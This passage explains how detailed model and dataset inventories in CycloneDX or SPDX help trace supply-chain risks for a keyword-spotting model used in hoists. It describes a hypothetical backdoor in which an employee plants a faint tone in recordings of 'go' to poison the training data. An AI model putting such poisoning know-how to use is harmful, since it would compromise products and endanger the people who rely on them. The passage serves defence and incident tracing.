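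An ordinary list might have one line for the keyword spotter, giving the supplier's name and a version number. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* points out that such lists concentrate on versions, licences and known vulnerabilities. They don't describe the training data or how the model behaves, and scanners that check them against databases of known flaws can't recognise a new backdoor. The lists are also hard to keep up to date because models are retrained frequently.

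Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For the keyword spotter, a useful entry would list the hashes of the float and int8 files, the name and version of the converter, the companies that handled the model, and the source of each set of recordings.

Suppose a data seller admits in 2028 that an employee added a faint tone to several hundred recordings of "go". The hoist maker could use a detailed list to identify within minutes which of its products contain a model trained on those recordings. If it had only a supplier's name and a version number, it would have to ask the supplier, who might not have kept a record either.
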